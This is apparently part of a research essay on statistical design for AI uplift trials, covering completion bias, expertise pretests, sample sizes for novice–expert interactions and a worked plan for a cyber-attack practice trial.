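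| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing times | 3, 4 and 5 hours | 2, 3, 4, 7, 7 and 7 hours |
| Unfinished after eight hours | 7 people | 4 people |
| Average among finishers | 4.0 hours | 5.0 hours |
| Average, counting unfinished attempts as eight hours | 6.8 hours | 6.2 hours |

AI saved an hour for each of the three novices who would have finished anyway, and it enabled three more to finish. It slowed nobody down, but the average time among novices who finished rose from four hours to five because the three extra finishers were slow. If all the experts finish either way and AI cuts their time from four hours to three, AI would appear to speed experts up and slow novices down when only finishers are compared.

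Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because it balances the groups that enter the trial, not the people who finish. The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If AI led slower people to give up early, perhaps after a run of bad suggestions, the finishers' times would overstate how fast the AI group was. In RAND's speed figures, the bias is likely to be worse for novices than for technical participants, because more novices are on the borderline of finishing.

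### What to report instead

The simplest improvement is to publish the completion rate in all four groups (novices and experts, with and without AI), not just the gains. Readers can then calculate whichever measure answers their question. Researchers should still choose one main outcome in advance, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends, because otherwise they could try several measures and emphasise the one with the most striking result.

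Smith and Sechrest give another reason to use several outcomes: an interaction may appear on one and not on others. They also point out that two treatments may reach the same result at different speeds. A trial with a deadline can make a difference in speed look like a difference in the result people can reach. For example, if novices need six hours to finish a task with AI and ten without it, their faster work would look like a gain in ability in an eight-hour trial.

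When few people finish a task, researchers can record how far each person got. Hong and colleagues had planned to count an intermediate milestone for each laboratory task, but the milestones came so late that they barely distinguished people who had made a good start from people who had made none. So they divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and used a statistical model to compare how far people got. Depending on the task, the model gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped people get further.

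Studies should measure progress as the share of all participants who reached each step. The success rate among those who attempted a step has the same flaw as speed among finishers, because the few people who reach the fourth step without AI are likely to be the most able. Progress is also a weak measure of harm by itself, since someone who completes four steps out of five has still failed. In the five-step task, the novice and the expert each gain about one step, but the expert's extra step is far more likely to be the one that completes the task.

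When researchers measure speed, they can treat unfinished attempts as censored, meaning they know only that the person would have needed more than the time allowed. A Kaplan-Meier curve uses these attempts to estimate the share of people who have finished by each point in time. Hong's team drew such curves and compared the average time to completion within the study period, including people who did not finish. On the cell-growing task, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). Times did not differ significantly on the other tasks or on the main outcome. The average leaves out any time saved after the deadline, so it can understate the gain for slow novices.

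Standard methods for censored times assume that people who leave early would have done about as well as those who stay. That is doubtful when people leave because they are stuck, so it is safer to count them as not finishing. Hong's team did this in their main analysis for the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. AI's advantage on the cell-growing task was then 13.5 points and narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, it was 17.2 points and significant (P = 0.025). Each arm had 64 of these people, so AI does not seem to have changed how many stayed, although it could have changed which ones did.

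*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's work instead of testing whether uplift occurred. Such a description can reveal why a novice got stuck, which a completion rate can't. But describing a few volunteers in detail can't establish whether novices or experts gain more, because chance differences between individuals could easily be larger than any difference between the groups.

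## Trial designs that can detect a difference between novices and experts

To find out whether novices or experts gain more from AI, a trial needs a good measure of expertise and usually many more people than the cyber and biology trials recruited.

### Measuring expertise

The easiest way to sort participants is by credentials, such as a degree, job title or years of experience. Credentials suit safety rules that refer to formal training, but people with the same job title can differ greatly in skill. Self-ratings allow finer distinctions, though people may judge themselves by different standards. The programmers in METR's study could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower, which is a reason to be wary of self-reported performance.

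A scored pretest measures skill directly by having everyone attempt the same problems without AI before the trial begins. The problems should resemble the trial's tasks, because the gas-law experiment suggested that people are experts only relative to the demands of a task. However, a thorough test takes time.

Kalyuga developed a faster test, in which people see a problem briefly and give only their first step towards the solution. Given the equation (3x − 5)/2 = 5, a beginner might write 3x − 5 = 10, while someone fluent in algebra might go straight to x = 5. In studies of algebra, coordinate geometry and arithmetic word problems, scores on these tests correlated with conventional test scores at up to 0.92, and testing was up to 4.9 times as fast. In another version, people see possible steps and quickly judge whether each is correct. This suits tasks with several good solutions, which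 probably include most security work.

Kalyuga tested these methods mainly on school subjects, so researchers would have to check that they work for cyber or biology tasks. One way is to see whether, among participants without AI, those with higher pretest scores do better on the trial's tasks. If they don't, either the pretest measures the wrong skill or the tasks are too hard or too easy to show differences in skill.

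Researchers also need to separate knowledge of the field from general ability and from skill at using AI. In OpenAI's biology trial, for example, the students used chatbots more than the experts did. Suppose knowledge of a field has no effect on uplift, but each standard deviation of skill with AI adds 5 percentage points. If knowledge and AI skill have a correlation of −0.4, a trial that measures only knowledge will show uplift falling by 2 points (5 × 0.4) for each standard deviation of knowledge. This would look like skill levelling, although the experts' only disadvantage was having used chatbots less.

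A regression can separate the aptitudes if researchers measure all three. The uplift becomes

b1 + b3·X + b4·G + b5·A

where X is skill in the field, G is general ability and A is skill with AI. Now b3 compares people with the same general ability and the same skill with AI. To measure A, researchers could ask people to answer questions on an unrelated subject with a chatbot that makes some mistakes. All these tests should come before random assignment, so that the treatment cannot affect the scores.

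### What a poor measure costs

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. At a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of the variation is luck. Luck puts some weaker people among the high scorers and some stronger people among the low scorers, which makes the two groups' uplifts look more alike. The interaction per standard deviation of test score shrinks by the square root of the reliability. Halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it, so the required sample grows as 1 divided by the reliability. A trial using a test with a reliability of 0.8 needs 25% more people than one using a perfectly reliable test, and a reliability of 0.5 doubles the number needed.

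Von Hippel and Schuetze consider this a minor problem in randomised experiments, because an interaction's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its two parts, and researchers who assign a treatment normally know who received it. Their view is reasonable if the pretest is good. But in AI trials, some people in the control arm may use AI anyway. If a fifth of them do, and gain as much as the AI arm, the measured uplift falls by a fifth and the required sample rises by 56% (1 ÷ 0.8²). The problem is worse if experts in the control arm use AI more often than novices do, because the experts' measured uplift then falls further and the trial may show levelling that isn't real.

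Researchers lose information when they divide people into "novices" and "experts" at the median score, as Kalyuga and Sweller did in their geometry experiment. Someone just above the median then counts the same as the top scorer. If scores are normally distributed, the split keeps 2/π of the information, or about 64%. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, compared the loss of statistical power to throwing away 38% of the participants. MacCallum and colleagues recommend keeping the full scores and using regression. A median split on a test with a reliability of 0.8 leaves about half the information (0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51), so the trial needs about twice as many people as it would with full scores from a perfectly reliable test.

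Scoring the outcome as pass or fail also wastes information, so a trial that records how far each person got can be smaller than one that records only who finished. By contrast, a test that uses only people's rank order is about 95% as efficient as one that uses their full scores, if those scores follow a normal distribution, according to *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

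### How many people a trial needs

Suppose N people take part, half of them novices and half experts, and researchers randomly give half of each group access to AI. This makes four cells of N/4 people each. Let σ be the standard deviation of results within each cell. The average result of n people has a variance of σ²/n, and the difference between two cell averages has a variance equal to the sum of their variances.

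The average effect of AI, called the main effect, compares two halves of the sample:

standard error = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the difference between two uplifts, so it uses all four cell averages:

standard error = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice as large, even though both estimates use the same people.

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With the usual 5% threshold, the true effect must then be about 2.8 standard errors. For the interaction, this gives

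N = (2.8 × 4σ ÷ interaction)² = (11.2σ ÷ interaction)²

Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes 4 times the sample. If the interaction is half as large, it takes 16 times the sample (Gelman 2018, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*). The table uses examples from Gelman's fuller account (2023), in which the treatment always adds 20 points on average.

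| Gain in one group | Gain in the other | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | The same |

Gelman regards the first row as a sensible default for treatments whose effect is fairly stable. It would be too pessimistic for a full expertise reversal, in which gains and losses partly cancel, so the main effect may be close to zero and harder to detect than the interaction.

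Now take a trial with 160 people and a pass-or-fail outcome. If about 30% pass, σ is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.458, and the interaction's standard error is

4 × 0.458 ÷ √160 = 0.145, or 14.5 percentage points.

RAND's cyber trial was about this size, and on its easiest chain novices gained 13 points more than technical participants did. A true difference of 13 points would be smaller than its own standard error, and the trial would have only about a 15% chance of detecting it. For 80% power, the trial would need

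(11.2 × 0.458 ÷ 0.13)² ≈ 1,560 people.

This is a rough guide, because RAND's actual precision depends on how it scored the chain and how many people were in each tier. The formula assumes four equal cells with the same spread of results, participants who don't affect each other, and no missing data. If only a quarter of the participants are experts, the trial needs a third more people.

Small trials also overestimate the effects they detect. In a trial of 160 people, a measured difference would have to exceed 28 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 13 points, any significant result in the right direction would be more than twice the true difference.

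Adding experts to a novice-only trial requires much more than doubling its size. About 200 novices are enough to detect an 18-point gain, which is what RAND's novices achieved. To show that experts gain 70% less, each cell must be four times as large, according to the statistics blog Data Colada, and adding experts doubles the number of cells. RAND's technical participants gained 72% less than the novices, so the required sample rises nearly eightfold, from 200 to 1,560.

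All these calculations depend on how large a difference researchers expect. The table gives the sample size needed for 80% power to detect differences of several sizes found in earlier research.

| Where the assumed difference comes from | Size in standard deviations | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of expertise reversal studies | 0.93 | About 145 |
| Business task in Argentina | 0.41 | About 750 |
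| RAND's easiest chain, treated as pass or fail | 0.28 | About 1,560 |
| Median published interaction in psychology | 0.05 | About 50,000 |

The last figure, from von Hippel and Schuetze, includes many interactions that nobody had a strong reason to expect, so it probably underestimates the interaction between AI assistance and expertise. The education figure comes from studies that compared clearly separated groups, and publication bias may have inflated it. The two AI trials are closer to what a new trial would measure, but their estimates are also uncertain. A planner who assumed a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations would need roughly 800 to 1,400 people.

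Most studies have far too little statistical power to detect an interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* (Sommet et al., 2023) examined 159 recent studies from influential psychology journals and found that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%.

### Testing each person with and without AI

If everyone works both with and without AI, a person's general level of skill cancels out when researchers subtract one result from the other. Let r be the correlation between the two results among people in the same group. The interaction's standard error becomes

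σ·√(8(1 − r)/N)

At r = 0.5, the trial needs 390 people instead of 1,560. At r = 0.2, it needs about 620. In simulations by Sommet and colleagues, combining within-person and between-person comparisons in this way increased power by 75% without a larger sample.

The order of the sessions with and without AI has to be random, which it was not in Meta's trial of Llama 3. Even then, people may remember what the AI taught them when they later work without it. If novices learn more from it than experts do, their results without AI improve more, and their uplift looks smaller than it is. Researchers can check for this by analysing the first session alone, since nobody has used the AI before it, but an estimate from one session is much less precise.

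### What each design can show

| Design | What it can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Novices and experts, each with and without AI | Which group gains more | Says nothing about people in between |
| Full range of pretest scores, with AI access randomised at every level | How uplift changes with expertise | Few people at the extremes |
| Only the highest and lowest scorers | Whether the extremes differ, using fewer people | Misses any peak in the middle |
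| No AI, a chatbot and an agent, plus the AI working alone | Whether the difference depends on how much work the AI does | Each level of help adds participants or sessions |
| Training the same novices and testing them at stages | Whether gaining expertise changes uplift | Slow, and trainees do not become professionals |

The cell that researchers most often leave out is experts with AI, which was the one missing from Zhang's trial.

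In the second design, researchers rank people by pretest score, divide them into small bands and randomly assign AI access within each band. This prevents the AI group from getting most of the highest scorers by chance. Researchers use the bands only for assignment and use each person's actual score in the analysis.

Restricting the range of expertise makes an interaction much harder to detect. If the standard deviation of pretest scores falls by half, researchers need four times as many people to estimate how uplift changes with expertise with the same precision. Preacher and Sterba reviewed seven education trials in one journal issue and found that six had restricted the range, usually to struggling students. Hong's biology trial had the same problem, since most participants had very little experience.

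Researchers should also avoid recruiting all the novices from one university and all the experts from one company, because any difference between the groups could then come from the organisations. Preacher and Sterba describe a 1941 study of arithmetic teaching in which drill seemed to suit abler pupils and explanations weaker ones. When Cronbach and Webb reanalysed the data, they found no significant interaction among pupils within the same classroom, and there were too few classrooms to establish a difference between classrooms.

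### Finding the point where AI stops helping

A regression on pretest scores estimates the uplift at every level of expertise, along with its standard error. The region of significance is the range of scores where the uplift is significantly different from zero. Preacher and Sterba describe how to find it with the Johnson-Neyman technique, which solves for the scores at which the uplift just reaches significance.

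Suppose 400 people take part in a trial marked out of 100, with σ = 20. Let X be the pretest score, measured in standard deviations from the average. AI adds 6 marks for the average person, and this gain falls by 5 marks for each standard deviation of expertise:

uplift = 6 − 5X

standard error = (2σ/√N)·√(1 + X²) = 2·√(1 + X²)

The standard error of the uplift is smallest for the average person and grows towards the extremes. The estimated uplift reaches zero at X = 1.2, so AI appears to hinder roughly the top 12% of participants. But the uplift is statistically significant (more than 1.96 standard errors from zero) only below X = 0.37 and above X = 5.9.

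The trial therefore shows that AI helps people up to slightly above average expertise. It does not show that AI harms anyone, because the estimated harm becomes statistically significant only at 5.9 standard deviations above average, and nobody scores that high. At X = 2, the estimated uplift is −4 marks, with a 95% interval from −12.8 to +4.8. A trial would need about 3,900 people for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 4 marks there. The interaction is still clearly significant, since its size, 5, is two and a half times its standard error of 2. So even a significant interaction with lines that cross can be weak evidence of a reversal, and researchers who claim a reversal should report the region of significance.

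This calculation also assumes a straight-line relationship between expertise and gains. Preacher and Sterba think such relationships are the exception, and give a hypothetical example in which people in the middle gain most, as they did in Seufert's experiment. A straight line fitted to such gains could be nearly flat, which would make it look as if expertise made no difference. A trial needs enough people in the middle to test whether the relationship is curved.

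### Recruiting only the extremes

If a pretest takes twenty minutes and the trial takes a whole day, it makes sense to pretest many people and admit only the highest and lowest scorers, who provide the most information. Feldt showed in 1961 that, for a weak relationship between normally distributed variables, power is greatest when each of these extreme groups contains 27% of the people tested. *Using the extreme groups strategy when measures are not normally distributed* reports simulations in which about the same percentage worked for most other distributions.

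With a normal distribution, comparing these two groups provides about 1.5 times as much information per participant as a sample drawn from the whole range. However, researchers have to test about 185 people for every 100 they admit. In *Gary McClelland agrees with me*, Gelman (2015) published McClelland's calculation that such a split also outperforms a median split, however strong the relationship.

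Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, warned that the method has drawbacks that many researchers overlook, including inflated standardised effect sizes. According to Preacher (2015), the method doesn't bias the slope, but a standardised effect from extreme groups should not be applied to the whole population or combined with others in a meta-analysis. Fisher, Guha and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme-groups designs in studies of dimensional phenomena*, point out that researchers can still use participants' full scores in the analysis.

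For studies of misuse, the most important drawback of testing only novices and experts is that the trial leaves out people with some training. If AI adds 5 points for novices, 20 for people with some training and 5 for experts, the trial will find no interaction, even though the middle group gains most. That group may also greatly outnumber the experts.

### Varying how much the AI does

A trial with several levels of help can test whether an agent closes a gap between novices and experts that remains with a chatbot. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time alone, 30% with a chatbot and 70% with an agent, while experts succeed 60%, 70% and 75% of the time. The experts' lead shrinks from 50 points to 40 with the chatbot and to 5 with the agent.

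Researchers should also run the AI alone on the same tasks many times, which requires no extra participants. Suppose novices using the AI succeed 72% of the time and experts slightly more often. If the AI alone also succeeds 72% of the time, the novices have added nothing and the experts very little. If it succeeds 90% of the time alone, both groups are lowering its success rate.

If each person works at only one level, a trial with three levels needs 50% more people than a trial with two levels to estimate each interaction equally well.

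### Why only training changes expertise

Random assignment to AI or no AI gives a fair estimate of how much novices and experts each gain. It doesn't show that expertise causes any difference in their gains, because experts differ from novices in other ways, such as motivation and experience with AI. Researchers can adjust only for the characteristics they measure.

Von Hippel and Schuetze point out that this problem disappears when researchers assign both variables at random. For expertise, that means randomly choosing which novices to train, then randomly assigning AI access within both the trained and untrained groups. Kalyuga notes that Tobias recommended this kind of prior training in 1976 as a way to vary people's knowledge. The untrained group could take an unrelated course of the same length, so that both groups receive the same time and attention.

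Testing the same people at several stages shows when an aid stops helping. Preacher and Sterba recommend at least three tests, because researchers who use only one can mistake a difference in speed for a lasting difference. The untrained group is still essential, because without it a fall in uplift could come from practice on the tests or from participants dropping out. The AI model must also stay the same, or an improvement in the AI could hide the effect of training.

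To find out whether professional penetration testers, who attack systems with their owners' permission, gain more than novices, a developer can compare the two groups without knowing what causes any difference. The cause matters when someone applies the result to real attackers. If penetration testers gain little because they rarely use chatbots, an equally skilled criminal who uses one every day might gain much more.

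Three months of training does not make someone a professional, and it can change people's confidence as well as their skill. A cyber trial could use ordinary security courses, which are widely available, but teaching volunteers about dangerous biology is much harder to justify.

### Guarding against false interactions

To show that novices gained more than experts, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects. A significant effect for novices and a non-significant one for experts isn't enough. Von Hippel and Schuetze illustrate this with Project STAR, a large experiment on class size in Tennessee. The estimated effect of small classes on kindergarten reading was 0.31 standard deviations for black students and 0.15 for white students, and many researchers claimed that black students gained more. But the difference between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.12), even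 with 5,761 students.

Low power also makes the significant results less trustworthy. Among significant interactions, the expected share that are false is

αF ÷ (αF + power × T)

where α is the significance threshold, and F and T are the numbers of false and true interactions that researchers test. With one false interaction for every true one and a threshold of 5%, 6% of the significant results are false at 80% power, and 22% at 18% power. If researchers test five false interactions for every true one at 18% power, 58% of the significant results are false.

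Von Hippel and Schuetze advise researchers to test only a few interactions and to register them before seeing the data. If a study tests 20 independent interactions and none is real, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The Holm correction limits this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

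A mechanism should predict each interaction and its direction. One example closely resembles the expertise reversal effect. Lessons on the sounds that letters make should help children who can't yet read words fluently and do little for those who can. Several studies have confirmed this prediction, though one large observational study did not. By contrast, a researcher who tests age, sex, income and education simply because the data include them has no reason to expect any particular result.

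They also recommend shrinking estimates towards the average, by an amount that depends on their precision. Each estimate's distance from the average is multiplied by

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and s is the estimate's standard error. Suppose true differences in uplift between experts and novices vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. A 13-point difference from the trial of 160 people, with a standard error of 14.5, would shrink to 1.4 points. The same difference from the trial of 1,560, with a standard error of 4.6, would shrink only to about 7. Researchers have run too few trials of this kind to know τ, so these numbers only show how little a small trial should change anyone's mind.

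### A worked design for a cyber trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps novices more than experts when they attack isolated practice systems, and whether an agent does. They screen volunteers with a rapid test, then give a longer pretest and short tests of reasoning and of skill with AI. They admit about 133 people in each of three bands: computer users with no security training, programmers and system administrators with some relevant knowledge, and professional penetration testers.

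Everyone works for three days, one with only the internet, one with a chatbot as well and one with an agent as well. The researchers randomly assign people within each band to one of the six orders. They also rotate three sets of challenges so that no set always goes with the same kind of help. The main outcome is the percentage of milestones a person reaches each day. Completion rates and times are secondary outcomes.

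In a pilot, the researchers choose challenges on which novices without AI reach about 20% of the milestones and experts about 60%, which leaves both groups room to improve. Some challenges include defenders who respond to the attack, as Sperisen and colleagues recommend. They also run the agent alone many times on each challenge. If the agent always succeeds, the researchers need harder challenges, because the result would otherwise depend only on how well people do without AI.

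The smallest difference in uplift they want to detect is 10 points. They assume that σ is 25 points and that the correlation between a person's results on different days is 0.5. There are two main interactions, one for each kind of AI, so with the Holm correction the smaller p-value must be below 0.025. The true effect then has to be about 3.08 standard errors for 80% power, instead of 2.8. The standard error must be no more than 10 ÷ 3.08 = 3.25, which requires

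N = 8 × (1 − 0.5) × 25² ÷ 3.25² ≈ 237 novices and experts.

This means about 120 people in each band, or 360 including the middle band. Recruiting 400 allows for one in ten to drop out. If the correlation between days were 0.3, the trial could still detect a difference of about 12 points.

Before the trial, the researchers register both interactions. They predict that the agent will help novices more, because it can do work that experts can already do. They make no prediction about the chatbot, since novices might gain more from its answers or experts might be better at choosing among them. Afterwards, they use everyone's full pretest scores to estimate how uplift changes with expertise, test whether this relationship is nonlinear and report the region of significance. They also adjust for skill with AI and analyse the first day separately to see whether the AI sessions affected later work.

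The researchers also decide in advance what would count as no important difference. Preacher and Sterba recommend an equivalence test, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie within a range of differences too small to matter. Here that range could be −10 to +10 points. The interval would extend about 7 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate within about 3 points of zero would support concluding that novices and experts gain about equally. An interval that included zero but extended beyond the range would be inconclusive.

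After the main trial, the researchers could randomly assign half of the 120 novices to a three-month security course and the other half to an unrelated one, then test everyone again on new challenges with the same AI models. For each kind of AI, this smaller study could detect a difference in uplift of about 13 points between the trained and untrained groups. If the trained novices gained less from the agent, the training must have reduced the agent's benefit, because the researchers assigned the courses at random.
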